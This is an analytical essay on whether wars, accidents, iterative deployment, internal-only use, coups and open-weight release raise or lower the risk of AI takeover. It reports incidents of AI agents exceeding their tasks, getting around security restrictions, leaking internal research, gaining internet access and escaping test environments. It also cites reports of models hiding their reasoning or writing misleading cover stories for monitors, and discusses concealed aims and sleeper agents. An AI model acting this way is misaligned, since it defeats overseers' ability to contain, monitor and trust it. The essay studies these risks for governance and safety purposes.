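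### Smaller wars

War could affect several conditions at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) covers every kind of war except those between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. There were 61 armed conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in a record that begins in 1946.

They propose three ways in which such wars could make loss of control more likely or more harmful.

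| Hypothesis | Evidence and reasoning | What could weaken or reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armies and governments deploy misaligned systems in haste | Wars such as the one in Ukraine have lasted longer than predicted, which makes delay more costly | Commanders may want predictable systems, and making AI safe may cost little performance |
| They give these systems riskier affordances | Long wars drain fragile states of staff and money, so AI becomes an attractive substitute for officials | People may keep the power to overrule AI, which might also improve record-keeping and reduce corruption |
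| Failures are harder to detect and contain | Militaries use increasingly autonomous systems, which may convince leaders that early deployment is decisive, and more systems interact in unpredictable ways | Satellite images and other public information may make conflict zones easier to observe |

The third hypothesis covers several difficulties. Outsiders may not know what is happening in a war zone. If they do see harm, they may be unable to tell whether an AI system caused it. Even if they can tell, there may be no one with the authority or safe access needed to shut the system down.

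This evidence is mostly about war, and it doesn't show that any war has made loss of control more likely. Kempkey and colleagues call this part of their study the most speculative and put no numbers on it. They also don't know whether smaller wars would create any more pressure to deploy AI than ordinary competition will. If not, war and racing would largely duplicate each other's effects, and their combined risk would be less than the sum of the two.

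All three hypotheses assume that weaker states or armed groups get highly capable AI. This assumption seems stricter than necessary, since the wars in question include some with a great power on one side. The US military's use of Maven against Iran is evidence that war can bring AI into wide military use, but not evidence that anyone lost control of it.

Kempkey and colleagues have better evidence that smaller wars intensify competition. Armies can see which AI-enabled weapons work in battle, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. The researchers think such wars probably speed up the race for military AI. A war could therefore lead to hasty deployment by making the race fiercer.

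These overlapping causes make the total effect hard to estimate. If the effects of war reinforce one another, studying them separately underestimates the danger. If they share a cause, such as the spread of capable AI, adding them up counts that cause more than once. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge both problems but don't estimate which is larger.

### Accidents that lead to caution

A visible accident can offset some of these effects by making people more careful. OpenAI and AISI both tightened their controls after their agents went beyond their tasks in the summer of 2026. If such an accident happens while AI systems are still too weak to take over, it could lower the risk from later systems.

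Because of the cancellation effect, Tan doubts that a "warning shot" of this kind would slow a winner-takes-all race. In Tan's model, a developer deploys once the prize for winning is at least I/π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the AI works safely. If deployment costs 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of working safely, the developer deploys once the prize reaches 12.5, whether a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 or 1,000.

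An accident would still help if it led to liability or a shared prize, Tan's two remedies. In the same example, a developer that had to pay an extra 50 if it deployed an unsafe system would wait until the prize reached 25. Tan suggests that developers post the money in advance, since nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe.

But Tan considers only accidents that make a catastrophe seem worse. An accident could also show that AI systems are less likely to work safely than developers thought. If developers lowered their estimate of π from 80% to 50%, the prize would have to reach 20 before they deployed, even without new rules. So accidents could slow a race within Tan's own model. They could also speed it up if each developer concluded that only its rivals' systems were unsafe, because it would then be more eager to deploy first.

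It is also unclear how long the caution lasts. In the small experiment on software defects, people's extra care after a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct task. Companies may remember failures for longer, but they also have to keep up with rivals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher include among their research questions how a warning shot could lead to useful change, and suggest studying how people reacted to similar events in the past.

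### How little researchers have measured

To find out whether the effects of two conditions add or multiply, researchers have to compare situations with neither condition, each one alone, and both together. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han couldn't do this for competition because every participant had a rival. It varied only the risk that players ran themselves. A new version could have some people develop the technology alone and others compete with a rival, and give reliable warnings of danger to only some people in each group. This would show whether rivalry makes people less likely to act on a warning. It would need many more participants, since detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

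There is nothing comparable to count for takeover itself. Stix and colleagues say it is an open question which combinations of capabilities, propensities and access create a risk "greater than the sum of its parts".

Even good accident records could mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards can change which disasters remain possible. Suppose two out of every ten disasters would be permanent, and new safeguards prevent one of those two and six of the other eight. One of the three remaining disasters is then permanent, so the permanent share rises from 20% to 33%. Someone who looked only at that share would think the safeguards had made things worse, although they had halved the number of permanent disasters.

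The automated-research loop may be the easiest interaction to study because AI companies already have much of the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how people oversee the work and what incidents occur. If incidents became more common at several companies as AI took over more of the research, that would support the link between automation and weaker oversight, though more capable models could be causing both changes.

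## Whether wide deployment lowers the risk instead

Supporters of wide deployment think societies learn to handle any technology by using it and correcting what goes wrong. In their view, holding AI systems back would only postpone those lessons until the systems were more dangerous. They also expect wide use to spread power among many people, which would make it harder for one system or group to take control.

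### Finding faults while they are small

In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system, watches how people use it, fixes problems and then releases a somewhat stronger one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for this approach in 2023 on the grounds that a society that met AGI all at once would have only one chance to get it right. A gradual transition lets people try the systems, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

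Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made the argument depend on how AI progresses. If weak systems give way to AGI in a sudden jump, developers learn little from the weak ones and should treat each system more cautiously than its abilities seem to require. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it at first withheld its GPT-2 language model. If progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers can make the next system safer by learning from the current one.

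An invented example shows how much this could help. A developer builds five models, each stronger than the last, and all five have a fault with a 30% chance of showing itself during each release. If the developer releases them in turn, the chance that the fault appears in at least one of the first four is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%.

A developer that released only the fifth model would have had no earlier chance to find it.

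The example assumes that the models share the fault. Robert Trager of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always differ so little. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive".

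Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-2, disputed the company's account of that model's release. OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so in his view it was already practising iterative deployment. He worried that the new account would lead OpenAI to keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That standard would be especially risky for takeover, because such evidence might not appear until a takeover happened.

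### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI still holds to the principle of iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called it one of the most important things the company had worked out, though not the only safety strategy. He could also imagine periods when the company would have to empower users less to make society more resilient.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the company considers a success for this approach. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods, then paused access because the model got around security restrictions in ways the existing tests had not captured. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed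 a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that wide deployment lowers the risk, because OpenAI found these faults when a small group of its own staff used the system. Millions of users would try things that employees never think of, but they would also be exposed to any faults the employees had missed.

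OpenAI had told one of its models to share some research results only internally, but the model published them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post but couldn't undo its effects, because other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited the results, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have done no harm, but a dangerous discovery would have spread in the same way.

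By November, OpenAI had begun requiring models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

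On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In 2023, the company had promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. So far it has changed the pace and the checks, but it still plans to give as many people as possible access to its systems.

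### Faults that stay hidden

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can recover from it. A system like Cotra's Alex, which behaves well until it can take over, would give them no such failure to learn from.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its models have no serious fault, a 10% chance that they have an ordinary fault, and a 10% chance that they have a concealed aim that a model will act on only once it can succeed. An ordinary fault again has a 30% chance of showing during each release. The developer then releases four models without an incident and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

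| Possibility | Before any release | After four releases without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| No serious fault | 80% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary fault | 10% | 2.6% |
| Concealed aim | 10% | 10.8% |

A clean record during gradual release is strong evidence against an ordinary fault, but it makes a concealed aim slightly more probable, because a model with such an aim would produce the same record. Customers who see only the record may give the models wider access. Gradual release would then increase the danger from a concealed aim while making people feel safer.

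The example assumes perfect concealment, which may be unrealistic. Weak models would probably hide an aim badly, and somebody among a billion users might notice. The model in OpenAI's July account told its user that it was working around a security check. If misbehavior is usually this easy to notice for several generations of models, developers will have time to learn how it arises.

That time may already be running out. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites employees and other sources who say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. The accounts are anonymous, and a model that misleads a monitor to finish a task doesn't necessarily have a lasting aim of its own. But the ability to mislead monitors is the one that would most undermine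 iterative deployment.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against expecting a takeover. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They don't think keeping control of AI will require drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

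Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason is that adoption is slow. A new method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in early reports but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to make organisations demand proof that an AI system does well in minor jobs before they give it major ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it was given a major job.

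Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People's brains are much the same as their ancestors', but people today are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. A very intelligent AI system could have little power if people limited what it could access, and people could use other AI systems to increase their own power. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to rely on familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, least privilege and automatic cut-offs, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that testing can address.

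The evidence on adoption is mixed. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI lightly, which fits a slow transition. But ChatGPT reached more than a billion people within about four years, and many Claude Code users switch off its permission checks. People seem to grant AI systems access quickly even though they reorganise their work slowly. The US military's use of Maven also suggests that caution may not delay adoption much when an organisation faces an enemy.

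Scott Alexander, a blogger who works with the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals often don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Doctors, for example, consult chatbots on their own initiative. AI companies also adopt their own systems much faster than hospitals do, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's production code. If a takeover began with a model that helped to train its successors, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection.

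The two camps later set out their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025. They wrote that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", but that strong AGI arriving in the near future would not be normal. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems, that the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree mainly about how soon and how suddenly much stronger systems will arrive. Someone who expects a dangerous jump in capability inside a laboratory can therefore still favour wide use of today's models.

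### Many systems under many owners

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, argue that societies become fragile when power is concentrated and more resilient when it is widely shared. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws. If different people controlled many capable systems, they could use some of them to expose or resist one that misbehaved. OpenAI similarly argues that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power.

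Whether wide deployment lowers the risk depends partly on whether defenders can share their defences. Suppose a rogue system controls 10% of the world's AI capacity, people use the other 90% for defence, and the system could attack any of 20 targets. If defenders have to protect each target separately, each gets an average of 4.5%, less than half of the 10% the attacker can use against any one of them. If one defence protects all 20, as a fix to widely used software can, defenders can put the full 90% into it.

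Cybersecurity is the strongest example for the argument that wide deployment lowers the risk. OpenAI thinks AI currently gives defenders a brief advantage, and wants them to use advanced models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models. The same fixes would make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape or to widen its own access. But they help only when organisations install them, and old computer systems often go unrepaired for years.

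The systems also have to be different enough to check one another. If a thousand companies all rent the same model, their systems share the same flaws and could all fail at once, including the ones used for defense.

More owners of AI systems can also mean more developers in a race. But three closely supervised companies could serve a billion people, so access to AI can spread without adding developers. This arrangement would spread some of the power while keeping the number of racing labs small, although the revenue from a billion customers would make winning the race more valuable.

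### Keeping the strongest models inside companies

If wide release is too dangerous, a company could use its best models only in-house. According to Mills, who drew on more than two dozen sources, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this in November 2026. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

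OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

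Keeping a model internal does remove some dangers. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, and rivals can't copy it by studying its answers. The company also has fewer copies and fewer kinds of access to monitor. It could still sell some of the benefits. OpenAI has suggested releasing tools or technologies that a model develops instead of the model itself, or limiting access to trusted users.

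But the most serious known incidents happened before release, so keeping the models off the market would not have prevented them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the state says the company's agents escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reported.

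Limiting models to internal use could even raise the risk. A company that can't sell access to its best model has more reason to use it for AI research, where a misaligned system could influence its successors. Outside researchers also couldn't test the model, and governments might not know how capable it was. In Fudenberg and Koh's second race model, the longer firms can keep a lead secret, the harder it is for them to maintain a slower pace.

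### Coups by a small group

Concentrated access to AI could also help people seize power, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. If a plan needed 100 officers and each independently had a 95% chance of cooperating, all 100 would cooperate only 0.6% of the time. These numbers are not from the paper, and real coups don't need everyone to cooperate. If 100 copies of one model replaced the officers, whoever decided how to train the model could determine whether all of them cooperated.

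The three researchers identify three ways AI much more capable than today's could make a coup easier. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Exclusive access makes the other two easier, because these systems could advise a president on which loyal systems to install, or help a company's head hide a loyalty from inspectors.

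A coup of this kind could turn into an AI takeover if the plotters relied on AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup might succeed for a while before the systems seized power for themselves. By then the new ruler might have replaced the people who could have stopped the systems.

They favour wider access as a remedy. They recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent parties, audit models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. These measures spread capabilities among institutions that can watch one another, which doesn't require giving everyone access.

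The advice conflicts with one result from the race models. In both of the models Polborn worked on, a lone developer is safer than two because it has no rival to beat. For coups, a sole leading project is the most dangerous case. A government that merged its country's labs to end a race would therefore need to let outsiders see and use what the merged project built, or it would reduce the danger from racing but raise the risk of a coup.

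### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for both sides. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. No company can keep that model's capabilities to itself. Researchers can study its internal workings without the developer's permission, and a business that runs its own copy doesn't depend on a supplier. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that open models could help with cybersecurity and wherever users need to keep data under local control.

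A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. If it finds a fault in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can replace every copy at once. Suppose instead that a million faulty copies of an open model are running on other people's computers, and that each month half of the remaining copies are replaced with a corrected version. After three months 125,000 faulty copies would still be running, and after ten months almost 1,000. Anyone who preferred the faulty version could keep it indefinitely. OpenAI therefore thinks that before developers publish a model's weights, they should consider how a malicious user could modify it.

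A misaligned open-weight model would not need to escape, because people would already have copied it to machines its developer doesn't control. The developer would therefore have no chance to switch it off before it spread. This matters little if the model is too weak to do lasting damage, but it matters if the model is strong enough to take part in a takeover.

People often cite GPT-2 in this debate. Altman now calls the worry about releasing its weights misplaced, and the model did turn out to be too weak to cause much harm. But one harmless release is little evidence about much stronger models, and OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn the weights if the worry had been right. Releasing the model in stages delayed full publication by a few months and gave people a chance to find problems first.

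Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models as part of a resilience strategy, in which society prepares to absorb harm instead of trying to limit the technology to a few holders. They fear that restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure. But they acknowledge that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one were possible. Their support for openness depends on their judgement that AI will develop like earlier technologies.

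Restricting the strongest models may only delay wide access to their capabilities. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If they reached it in a year, withholding a model now would give defenders a year to prepare. The delay would help much more if defenders used it to fix software and test safeguards.

### What evidence would favour each side

Supporters of wide deployment would have a stronger case if serious faults regularly appeared first in weaker models, while they were still easy to correct, and if fixing them also prevented trouble in the next generation. They could test this by using one model's faults to predict the next model's before the new one is released. If outside users kept finding important problems that employees had missed, that would support public release in particular.

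The case that wide deployment lowers the risk would look much weaker if researchers discovered that a model had concealed an aim through months of ordinary use. Forethought notes that researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. To test for this kind of concealment, a developer could mix such models with normal ones in a simulated release and see whether its monitors and users could tell them apart. If they could not, that would be a strong reason not to rely on a model's clean record, though success would not prove that they could detect a concealed aim that arose naturally.

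Finding faults through deployment lowers the risk only if people can respond in time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's means of controlling them, and stress that neither has an agreed scale. Deployment affects both, because it teaches developers about faults but also gives them money and experience for building stronger models. OpenAI said in 2023 that safety needed to advance faster relative to capabilities. Fewer serious incidents after each successive release, even as models took on longer and riskier tasks, would suggest that control was catching up.

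Incident reports could also help settle the argument over internal use. OpenAI is developing a system for reporting consequential cases of misalignment, including cases inside the company. If serious incidents remained concentrated in research and testing, limits on public release would leave much of the danger in place. A fair comparison of internal and public use would have to account for the fact that companies keep their strongest models internal and sometimes remove the models' safeguards for tests.
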